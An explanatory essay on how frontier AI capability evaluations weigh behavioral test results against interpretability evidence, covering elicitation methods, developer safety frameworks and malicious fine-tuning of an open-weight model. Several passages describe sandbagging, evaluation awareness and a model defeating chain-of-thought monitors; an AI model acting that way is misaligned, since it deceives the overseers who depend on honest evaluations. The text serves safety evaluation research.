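# Why AI capability evaluators trust behavioral tests over evidence from inside the model

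## What counts as behavioral evidence, and what as internal?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would make serious harm easier, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. AI developers, government bodies and independent testing organizations run these evaluations on the most powerful models. A capability here means what a model can do on a kind of task under stated conditions. Behavioral evidence of a capability comes from the model's outputs and its results on tasks. Internal evidence comes from the numbers inside the model, which researchers read with specialized tools. Evaluators give behavioral evidence much more weight.

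Several developers have published safety frameworks that name capability thresholds, levels of capability at which the developer must bring in stronger safeguards. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, an assessment is meant to determine whether a model has any of the capabilities named in advance. The developer then uses the result to decide on safeguards or further development. The tests vary widely in cost. If a new model does consistently worse on biology benchmarks than an older one that the developer already judged safe to release, the developer may stop testing. If not, it tests for particular skills whose absence holds would-be attackers back. In the more expensive tests, novices attempt a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, and the developer compares how far they get.

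### From a test score to a decision

If a model scores badly on tests of a dangerous capability, the developer still needs an argument that it is safe to release. The standard argument, called the inability argument, is that the model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing even after good elicitation, which is testers' work to bring out a model's best performance. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a version in which the system is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tries to.

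*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to hacking. The template starts from a risk model, which specifies an attacker, a method and a target. For example, someone without technical training might use an AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Evaluators can't test that on a real power grid, so they choose proxy tasks that are safe to run and that a model should do well on if it could do the real thing. For hacking, the usual proxies are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system and retrieves a hidden string of characters. The evaluators then set a passing mark, which the paper bases on human performance. The model must not raise the untrained attacker to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up, so someone has to measure how both groups do on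 the exercises unaided. The evaluators then run the tests and document that the elicitation was thorough enough.

Evaluators reach their conclusion by following the same steps in reverse. If the model scores below the threshold, they infer that it lacks the skill the exercises measure, that it therefore would not help with the real attack, and that it therefore adds no unacceptable risk of this kind. Any of these inferences can be wrong. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks on which the model happens to do badly, and a hostile state may have better training material than the evaluators do.

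Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, add that the model has to stay incapable for as long as it is in use, even though users may modify it and techniques may improve, and that the people who think up the attack routes have to be about as inventive as real attackers. Both are hard to establish, so they ask for a margin of safety in which the model also fails at noticeably easier versions of the task. They also point out that a developer can show that a model has a capability just by letting it succeed, but to show that it lacks one, the developer has to rule out that it would have succeeded under better handling. This is why elicitation takes up so much of an evaluator's effort. They expect the argument that a model is incapable to eventually stop working, since a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

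This structure doesn't specifically require task results. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that inability arguments typically rest on capability evaluations, but adds in a footnote that one could in theory rest on an understanding of the system instead.

### The ladder of elicitation

Suppose a developer has a new model and fifty capture-the-flag exercises. Each exercise provides the code of a small program with ten functions (separate blocks of instructions), exactly one of which contains a security flaw. The solver has to find the flaw and exploit it to reach a hidden string. Apprentices working unaided solve about twenty exercises, so the developer sets the threshold at twenty. The model solves two when given a plain request.

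That score might come from a weak model or from a clumsy test. To find out which, evaluators try progressively stronger elicitation methods, but their access to the model limits which ones they can use. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals and the ability to train the model further on one's own data. White-box access is unrestricted and includes training the model toward an objective that the tester designs.

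| Rung | What the tester does | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | Describes the task, rewords it, adds examples | Black-box |
| Tools and scaffolding | Adds a browser or command line, and software that lets the model work in many steps | Black-box |
| Version without refusals | Queries a copy that skipped the training to decline harmful requests | Black-box, but the developer has to supply the copy |
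| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Trains the model on worked solutions | Grey-box |
| Reinforcement learning | Lets the model try, and rewards success | Training access, up to white-box if the tester designs the objective |

The lower rungs fix failures that have little to do with skill. A model without a command line cannot run the code it writes. In the invented case, the model solves five exercises once it has a command line, but it declines another eighteen, saying that hacking is harmful. Such refusals are poor evidence of inability because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, even attackers with few resources can get around them with trick prompts or a little further training. Some developers therefore keep low-refusal versions purely for testing. In the example, the low-refusal version solves eight exercises.

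Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a chosen set of examples or rewards. In the supervised form, people solve exercises similar to the task being tested, and the developer trains the model on the record of what they did. Clymer and colleagues call this the "gold standard" for inability arguments. If the model still fails, that is strong evidence that it cannot do the task the way people demonstrated, though it may be able to do it another way. The demonstrations may also be too few or too alike, or the training run may go wrong. Clymer and colleagues concede that researchers do not understand the method's assumptions well.

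With reinforcement learning, the model doesn't have to solve a task the way a human would. Clymer and colleagues nonetheless count failure after this training as weaker evidence of inability, because the method strengthens behavior that already earns reward and does little to make the model search cleverly for new behavior. If the model solves almost no tasks, there is very little to strengthen. In the invented case, training on demonstrations raises the score to ten, and reinforcement learning doesn't change it.

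How thoroughly an evaluator must try to elicit a model's capabilities depends on the attacker in the risk model. Goemans and colleagues accept limited effort for unskilled attackers, but for sophisticated ones they want evaluators to use the full range of elicitation methods and repeat them until the returns diminish. Anyone with the hardware can use all of these methods on an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters so that anyone can modify it. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of closed models often get only black-box access, so they cannot fine-tune the models themselves.

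### Reading the inside

A language model converts text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers, and the last one produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. The weights are the fixed numbers, learned in training, that determine these transformations. The activations are the temporary numbers the model computes as it processes a particular text. Interpretability researchers study both to explain why a model behaves as it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys their methods.

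A probe, one of the simplest sources of internal evidence, is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect whether some information or state is present. In *Inside-Out*, for example, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked small open-weight models about 2,000 factual questions. When a model's first answer was right, they kept it as a positive example, then drew more answers to the same question until they got a wrong one, which they used as the negative example. They fed each question and answer back through the model, recorded the activations, and fitted a linear classifier (roughly a weighted sum) to separate right answers from wrong ones. The classifier estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that an answer is correct. Training it does not change the model.

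That number is easy to over-read. Gekhman and colleagues asked a model called Gemma 2 which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. The model strongly favored BMW, and in 1,000 attempts it never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". The probe gave "Volvo Buses" 0.465, "Volvo" 0.080 and "BMW Group" 0.065, with the other wrong answers lower still. Anyone who applied a cut-off of one half would reject every candidate, the right ones included. As a ranking, though, the scores are perfect, and it is the ranking that Gekhman and colleagues measure:

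$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer outscores the wrong one}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

Two right and four wrong candidate answers make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The probe orders all eight correctly, so K, the share of pairs ordered correctly, is 1. The model's own probability of producing each answer orders only three correctly, so K is 0.375. Across about 1,700 test questions and three models, the probe scored on average 40 percent higher than the best measure based on output probabilities, with gaps ranging from 14 percent for one model to 57 percent for another. In 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 tries.

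Researchers train a sparse autoencoder without labels. Single numbers inside a model seldom stand for one thing, so this second network learns to break each activation into a few active "features" from a very large set, and to rebuild the original activation from them. Researchers then look at which texts activate a feature and try to interpret it. One feature might respond to legal language, another to a certain kind of programming error. They label features only after training, whereas someone training a probe decides beforehand what to look for. Sparse autoencoders have no clear advantage for finding a concept that already has a name. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which their features did not consistently beat simple linear methods.

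### One model, two findings

Researchers can also test the model on the fifty exercises by training a probe on its activations, using several hundred other programs in which they have labeled each function as flawed or sound. The probe gives the flawed function the highest score in 41 of the fifty exercises, while random guessing would identify it in about five. Yet the model itself solves only ten, even after all that elicitation.

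The score of ten measures performance on the whole task. Under these conditions, the model usually fails to get from the code to the hidden string. The score doesn't show why it fails, or whether better demonstrations or a better scaffold would double its score. The exercises might also be poor stand-ins for a real attack, in which case the developer would learn little from even a firm result.

The 41 shows that the activations carry information that separates flawed functions from sound ones, but the model may not use it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats it as well established that finding information in a representation with a probe does not show that the information affects the output. It is also uncertain what the information is. The flawed functions may tend to be the ones that handle user input, and the probe may be detecting that instead. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't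 Know?* (2025) reports a confusion of this sort. In its experiments, the hidden states mainly reflected whether a model was recalling stored associations, and false answers based on such associations had hidden states much like those of true answers. The ranking test of Gekhman and colleagues guards against part of this problem by comparing many answers to one question, but it does not settle what the probe has found.

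Finding the flaw is also only part of the exercise, and the researchers gave the probe the ten candidates. Gekhman and colleagues likewise had to add the right answer by hand wherever the model never produced it. When they used the probe only to choose among answers the models had produced, accuracy rose from 21.2 percent to 23.7 percent. With the right answer added to the candidates, it reached 32.0 percent. A user who did not already have the right answer therefore could not benefit from much of what the probe could recognize.

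An evaluator could still use the 41. Suppose the team builds a scaffold in which the probe directs the model to the suspect function, then runs the fifty exercises again, and the score rises to 25. The model with this scaffold has passed the mark, and the evidence for that is a task result.

### Where the line runs

Whether evidence counts as behavioral or internal depends on where the tester reads the result. Fine-tuning results are behavioral evidence, even though fine-tuning is a deep intervention that changes the model's weights. To learn what the model can do afterward, the tester runs the exercises again and counts the successes rather than inspecting the weights.

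The kind of access an evaluator has is separate from the kind of evidence they gather, and the labels for access vary. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, class fine-tuning as white-box access, alongside interpretability. Charnock and colleagues class ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, together with a view of some activations. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, sort methods into black-box, model-internals and training-based. These schemes are reasonable for deciding what access a developer should give to whom, but they do not match the split between behavioral and internal evidence. An evaluator who has the full weights but uses them only to fine-tune and retest the model has gathered only behavioral evidence.

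### Capability and tendency

Clymer and colleagues use different arguments for what a model can do and what it tends to do. An inability argument is that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting. A trustworthiness argument is that it will not, even though it could. Refusals are evidence of what a model tends to do. The invented model refused eighteen exercises, which may be welcome in a product, but the developer learned nothing about its ability to solve them until a version without refusals attempted them and solved three.

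A tendency can also hide a capability, as when a model sandbags, performing below its true capability on an evaluation. Goemans and colleagues distinguish this from "prosaic underelicitation", where the testers did not try hard enough, though both leave the score too low. In 2024 they thought models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of deliberate sandbagging. A year later Taylor and colleagues wrote that frontier models already had many of the prerequisites, such as behaving differently under evaluation and lowering their performance to the level of a weaker system. To study the problem, researchers train password-locked models to perform badly unless the prompt contains a specific string. Because the researchers have the password, they know the model's true capability and can check whether a given method uncovers it.

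The hypothetical model solved ten exercises, while its activations distinguished 41 flaws. A sandbagging model might produce these results, but so would a model that can detect insecure code and can't write the attack. Training on demonstrations raised the score only from eight to ten, which is evidence against sandbagging. How strong that evidence is depends on how reliably such training recovers a skill that a model is holding back.

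## What do evaluators actually rely on?

Clymer and colleagues call fine-tuning on demonstrations the gold standard for showing that a model cannot do something, but developers' rules mostly don't require it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, asks for fine-tuning only in some cases. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, required a basic form of it in 2025 but has no such rule in its July 2026 policy. Google DeepMind doesn't name it among the methods it uses to bring out a model's capabilities. All three base capability findings mainly on behavioral evidence and only occasionally train the model on the dangerous task as well.

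The companies wrote these frameworks for themselves and can change them at will, but legislators have borrowed from them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research group GovAI, lists California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that build on the frameworks.

### What OpenAI requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to approximating the full capability that the attacker in its risk model could extract. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, and run it at its highest settings with the best scaffolds available. They are also supposed to match the access attackers will have. OpenAI's example is fine-tuning a model whose weights it is going to release. The rule doesn't require testers to train a model on the task if the model stays on OpenAI's servers.

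In the invented case of the fifty hacking exercises, the low-refusal version with a command line solved eight, and training on demonstrations raised that to ten. Under OpenAI's rule, testers could report eight if the model stays closed and ten if the company publishes it. If the passing mark were twenty, both scores would fall below it. If it were nine, whether the same model passed would depend on how OpenAI planned to release it.

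That is reasonable as long as outsiders can't train the closed model. OpenAI partly addresses this condition by treating a new fine-tuning service as a change that can require new testing. Theft is harder to address. OpenAI requires its "High" security standard for models that cross the corresponding capability threshold, so a closed model that stays just under the threshold without fine-tuning doesn't have to meet it. A thief could then do the training that the testers skipped. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do and promises to allow for the uncertainty, but it doesn't specify how large a margin it will use.

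Before release, OpenAI's evaluators first run automated tests on every model the framework covers. For each test, a score set in advance indicates that the model may have reached a threshold. If the company needs more evidence, it can commission "deep dives" such as attacks by human experts, laboratory studies in biology or tests by outside organizations. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides.

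The group may weigh all the available evidence and request any further investigation, so it could ask for a probe. But OpenAI never mentions reading a model's activations when it describes how it measures capabilities. Its example of evidence beyond the scores is information about how robust the evaluation methods were. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so the details may soon change.

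### Anthropic's disappearing elicitation rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) once set a more demanding rule, requiring the company to make a positive case that a model was safely below each threshold. Anthropic had to map the likely threats and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Its researchers then had to show that they could not elicit sufficiently useful results even with enough resources to simulate realistic attackers. They also informally forecast how much the scores might rise before the next round of tests with further training and better elicitation. If Anthropic couldn't make the case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

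Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic told its testers to assume that someone might steal the weights, so it required tests on models without the safety training that could hide a capability. The minimum was "basic finetuning for instruction following, tool use, minimizing refusal rates". This prepares the model to take a test, much as the low-refusal version does, but is far less than training it on worked solutions to the test's own problems. Anthropic promised only to "consider" how much more an attacker could gain from fine-tuning. It also left a margin in case someone stole or modified the model in the months after testing, but conceded that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

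Testing can fall short even when the rules are modest. Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that some of the company's evaluations had lacked "basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting". Best-of-N means keeping the best of several attempts, and chain-of-thought prompting means asking the model to reason in steps before it answers. Neither requires access to the weights. Anthropic judged the risk of serious under-elicitation to be low, and perhaps it was, but these techniques are among the easiest improvements a tester can make.

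The rules have also become less specific with each major rewrite. Anthropic's original 2023 policy set aside 1 percent of compute for elicitation and called for a sixfold buffer between the tested model and the threshold. In 2024, Anthropic replaced both with a more general duty to match the expected efforts of attackers, because it thought the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It rewrote the policy from scratch in February 2026.

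The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 8, does not require elicitation. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is low, and it publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. These contain the capability and alignment evaluations, their results and, "as appropriate", other evidence.

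That wording would let Anthropic use evidence from inside the model in a capability finding, but it would also let Anthropic fine-tune less than before without breaking its policy. Readers would have to check each Risk Report to find out which had happened.

### Google DeepMind and the wider field

The central tests in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) are "early warning evaluations", which estimate how close a model is to a dangerous level of capability. The company sets alert thresholds below that level to give itself time to respond before a later model reaches it. It aims to test models with suitable scaffolding, more inference compute (letting the model work longer on a problem) and "other augmentations". Those could include fine-tuning, but a team could reasonably claim to have met this aim without ever fine-tuning a model.

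If the assessment finds that a model has reached none of the listed levels, Google DeepMind considers its risk acceptable, since the model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute much to severe harm. This inability argument depends almost entirely on how well the evaluators elicited the model's capabilities.

Google DeepMind also considers facts about how a model was built, which are neither behavioral nor internal evidence. To decide whether a new version of a model needs a full assessment, its staff look at the model's size and provenance as well as its benchmark scores. Anthropic similarly retested a model in 2025 after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Such facts help evaluators decide when to test again, but they don't show whether a model can, for example, design a pathogen.

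Many other companies promise less than these three. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, compared company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found provisions on capability elicitation in seven of them and on accountability in twelve. Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI appear elsewhere in the comparison but not on the elicitation list. Anthropic is on that list, so the list shows what companies had written down at some point and doesn't reliably show what they require today.

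### The evidence behind recent findings

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in 2026 is an example of how the rules are applied. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards, so a few days of test results can interrupt a model's development.

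OpenAI's August statement meant that the inability argument had failed, because the company could no longer show that Astra was too weak. On September 1, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that, after gathering more evidence and running additional evaluations, it believed Astra did meet the threshold. It is easier to prove that a model has a capability, as OpenAI now claimed, than to prove that it lacks one.

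Sometimes the evidence comes from real targets instead of practice systems. OpenAI released a specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of customers in November and also rated it Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, classed as high severity. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

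The model is finding real flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla has begun to release fixes, so this evidence doesn't depend on whether a capture-the-flag exercise is a good proxy. But the Critical threshold concerns what a model can do without human intervention, and the researchers used the model as a tool. The number of flaws alone doesn't show how much of the work the researchers did themselves.

Negative findings are harder to establish than positive ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but none as High in AI self-improvement. If the first two ratings are too cautious, users get unnecessary safeguards, whereas an error in the third would mean that OpenAI had missed a capability.

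### When the tests run out

AI research itself is the area where ordinary task tests are becoming less conclusive. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. To rule this out, Anthropic considered it enough to show that a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below the threshold. But it acknowledged that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and needed "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

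Anthropic didn't use interpretability to settle whether the model could do a researcher's job. Instead, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The question then became how much harm the model might cause if it could do the job.

The current threshold goes further from task testing. Anthropic will consider it met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It will also do so if AI progress speeds up dramatically, for reasons that probably relate to automated research. "Dramatically" means double the rate, and Anthropic gives an example. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined yearly gain is

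$$3 \times 3 = 9$$

At double the rate, a single year would bring two years' worth of gains:

$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

That number depends on how fast the whole field is moving and how much of the speed is due to AI, so an evaluator can't find it by giving a model fifty exercises. In July Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if AI merely kept the overall pace from falling, even if progress would have been far slower without it. Two equally able models could therefore get different verdicts, depending on whether other sources of progress were slowing. "Capability threshold" is a loose name for this, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

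The other two companies have taken a similar approach. For machine learning research, Google DeepMind may use information about how much its own work has sped up. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, which could be observed only after it happened. All of this is still evidence about what models do. When tests provide too little evidence, companies look at the models' effects on real work, and nothing in these rules suggests that they would look at activations.

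### Different evidence for tendencies

Evidence from inside the model plays some role in judgments about its tendencies. For models that could automate research, Anthropic plans alignment assessments, which examine how Claude tends to behave. It wants them to draw on "mechanistic interpretability", the attempt to work out how a model's internal computations produce its behavior. Anthropic doesn't make the same request of capability assessments anywhere in its policy. A developer arguing that a model won't commit sabotage may offer capability assessments showing that the model lacks the ability and, separately, evidence that it lacks the propensity to deceive.

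Google DeepMind first assesses a model's capabilities against its list of levels, and considers the model's propensities mainly when deciding how much risk remains after safeguards. At one lower level, which concerns machine learning research and misalignment, it may accept a model because the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. But it doesn't prescribe methods that look inside the model to establish this.

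OpenAI's framework lists claims that could support the safety of a misaligned model, one that might cause harm on its own initiative. A developer might argue that the model can't act autonomously, that it consistently applies human values in new situations, or that it has shown very few signs of deception. Testers could establish all of these from behavior. So it would be an exaggeration to say that developers trust internal evidence about tendencies but not about capabilities. Of the three developers, only Anthropic names internal evidence as a regular part of alignment assessment, and it uses that evidence to supplement a study of behavior.

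A decent reason for the difference is that one real success shows a model has a capability, but a hundred instances of good behavior don't show that it will behave well when it thinks nobody is watching. Anthropic worries in its policy that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It wants developers to examine whether models that do much of the risk assessment work have corrupted the evidence.

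The same reasoning applies to a failed capability test, though, since a model that recognizes a test may also sandbag. Evidence from inside the model could then help determine whether the low score is genuine, so one would expect evaluators to make an exception here to their general preference for behavioral evidence.

OpenAI comes close to the issue but does not make that exception. It lists sandbagging as a subject for research and suggests that evaluators either find an elicitation method that overcomes it, which is more behavioral testing, or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored had it tried. Setting that bound requires an estimate of the hidden performance, and OpenAI does not specify how to get one.

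Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its capability assessment, in a section just before the conclusion of the chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Whether the model has these tendencies directly affects how much its test scores can be trusted. The blogger thezvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model is much more aware of being evaluated and that the evidence on how much this matters is mixed.

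According to the same commentary, the text in which Argon reasons before answering is readable by default, but the model can often defeat monitors of that text when it has a motive to, though doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. This reasoning text is part of the model's output, so a tester who reads it is still gathering behavioral evidence. The drop in performance is mildly reassuring for tests of difficult skills, since a model that hides its reasoning may struggle with the task. It offers less protection against a model that fails on purpose, which doesn't need to solve the task.

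### What outside testers can do

Independent testers could check a developer's claims by fine-tuning the model or reading its activations, but Charnock and colleagues reported that testers often get only black-box access. Task-specific fine-tuning is therefore far from the norm outside the companies too, as much because developers hold the weights as because of anyone's views about what counts as good evidence.

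The frameworks do little to widen this access. OpenAI promises to work with third parties on capability evaluations only if it decides that a model needs deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Anthropic provides for external review of its Risk Reports and wants reviewers who know how evaluations can mislead, but it commits to giving them only the unredacted report and some answers to their questions. It has to complete such a review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, although a company trust can also request one. Reviewers can find gaps in the elicitation, but the review procedure gives them no right to do the missing elicitation themselves.

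Google DeepMind may consult outsiders "where appropriate". In the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomes parts of the latest update but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. In practice, the company uses outside testers, and the Argon report has sections on independent external testing.

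OpenAI has since promised outside evaluators more access. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, an Italian news report, describes a plan to admit them throughout development and after release, with several evaluations running in parallel for weeks or months. Evaluators would examine dangerous capabilities and, separately, serious misalignment incidents. Their access would be "proportionate" and subject to legal, security and intellectual property limits. How much they can learn beyond what OpenAI has already told them will depend on whether they can fine-tune the models or see their activations.

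### The reasons companies give

The companies say they choose their elicitation methods mainly with attackers in mind. OpenAI wants to approximate what a hostile user could extract. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic asked what realistic attackers could do with scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. Google DeepMind warns that others may put far more effort into eliciting capabilities than it puts into assessing risk, so it wants its evaluations to be conservative. It makes an exception for machine learning research, because it doesn't expect anyone else to work much harder at that than it does.

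OpenAI also gives a practical reason for using behavioral tests, which is that it releases models more often than it used to and needs tests that can keep up. It therefore uses automated evaluations with cutoff scores set in advance. It closely tracks a dangerous capability only if it can build or adopt evaluations that measure it. Its thresholds for dangerous capabilities describe tasks, such as helping a novice create a known biological threat. A task result can be compared with such a threshold fairly directly, while someone with a probe reading would first have to explain what it implies about the task.

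In describing how they measure capabilities, none of the three companies argues that internal methods are too unreliable to use. The doubts they express are about evaluation in general. Anthropic called the science of evaluation immature, and Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. The case against internal evidence comes from researchers, who point out, for example, that a probe can find information the model never uses. Evaluators inside the companies may well agree, but the companies' rules don't give this as their reason.

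The companies also don't defend task tests on the grounds that outsiders can easily understand the results. Thezvi, who reads such reports closely, complained that the Argon report often gave scores with no way to tell what they meant. How well readers can understand a score depends on how well the report explains the task, the elicitation and the passing mark.

| Body | Strongest elicitation named | Role of internal evidence |
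|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Low-refusal version with the best scaffolds; fine-tuning if the weights will be public | None named for measuring capabilities |
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | Basic fine-tuning for instructions, tools and fewer refusals | None named for capability assessment |
| Anthropic, 2026 policy | No specific requirement | Named for alignment assessments only |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 framework | Scaffolding, inference compute and "other augmentations" | None named for capability assessment |
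| Outside testers of closed models | Often prompting, tools and scaffolds only | Often out of reach, for lack of access |

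## Does fine-tuning match what an attacker would do?

The companies say they elicit capabilities because attackers will. This reason is clearest for open-weight models. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can retrain the model, and the developer can't recall it. The danger then depends on how well the model could perform after retraining, and the published version's score is a poor guide to that. Testers can measure this performance by retraining the model themselves and repeating the exercises. If they train a probe instead, they measure something else and still have to work out what an attacker could do with it.

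In symbols, let s(m) be the model's score on a dangerous task after some modification m, and let A be the set of modifications that a given attacker could carry out. The developer wants to know

$$R = \max_{m \in A} s(m)$$

A tester tries some modifications and records the best score. If the attacker could have done everything the tester did, that score can't be higher than R, apart from luck. It may be much lower than R if the attacker has better data or a cleverer idea. Fine-tuning therefore gives a lower bound on R, and the tester hopes to have tried hard enough for the bound to be close to R.

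In the invented case of the fifty hacking exercises, the model solved ten after training on demonstrations. An attacker who repeated that training would also get about ten. The probe picked out the flawed function in 41 exercises, but no one has modified the model so that it solves 41. To estimate a modified model's score from the probe result, the tester would need to know how much training a model needs before it uses information that a probe can find, and there is no accepted rule for that.

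Evaluators also have to infer from the fine-tuning score how the model would perform in a real attack, since the exercises are only proxies for one. Someone who relies on the probe has to make that inference and also infer from the probe how the model would perform on the exercises.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks developers to consider the full range of variants people might make from a published model, and it treats worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before release. Besides fine-tuning, it lists pruning parts of the network, merging it with other models, and steering it, which means altering its activations while it runs. Steering comes from research on model internals, so an attacker may well use that research. A tester who copies the attack would still judge it by what the steered model can do. The need to match attackers is therefore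 a reason to judge results by behavior, but it doesn't favor fine-tuning over other ways of changing a model.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a test of this sort before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call the method malicious fine-tuning. They used it on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to find out whether an attacker could push the model to OpenAI's High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would add much to what people could already do with other open models. They left out AI self-improvement because gpt-oss was far from High in that area and they doubted that a little more training would change that.

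OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker, either a person or a group, who knows machine learning, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect data on the dangerous subject and can spend millions of dollars on computing time. This attacker can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers played the attacker using OpenAI's own most effective training methods, which an outsider would struggle to match.

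The researchers first used anti-refusal training, which rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The researchers then used domain training to try to make it better at the dangerous subject. The model practiced relevant biology tasks with a web browser and cybersecurity capture-the-flag exercises with a command line.

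The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. They also compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table shows the results of OpenAI's four biology tests. Some of the expert baselines come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Biology test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open models |
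|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below | Level with all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on lab knowledge | 80% (consensus of experts); 63% (80th-percentile expert) | Between the two | One point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
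| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below | Below | Above all three |

The long written answers make the best case for retraining. The released model scored zero on them because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the experts, so testing only the released version would have missed this ability. The one-point lead over o3 on lab knowledge means much less, because o3 scored higher on that test in the model card, which used the release version of gpt-oss.

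SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. The score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and according to the model card ended three percentage points below o3's. Without hints, no model completed an attack on any of OpenAI's five simulated networks, which requires chaining several steps together.

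Wallace and colleagues have a plausible explanation. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Browsing didn't help much either, and the fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74 percent of attempts. Most failures had little to do with hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools or dropped a promising approach too early.

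The researchers tried training gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger model instead of human demonstrations. They also let the model choose among several possible next steps. No alternative gained more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts might help more, but the researchers estimate that an attacker would need 367 tries per exercise to reach 75 percent on the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws on their own computers could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

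### How the results entered the decision

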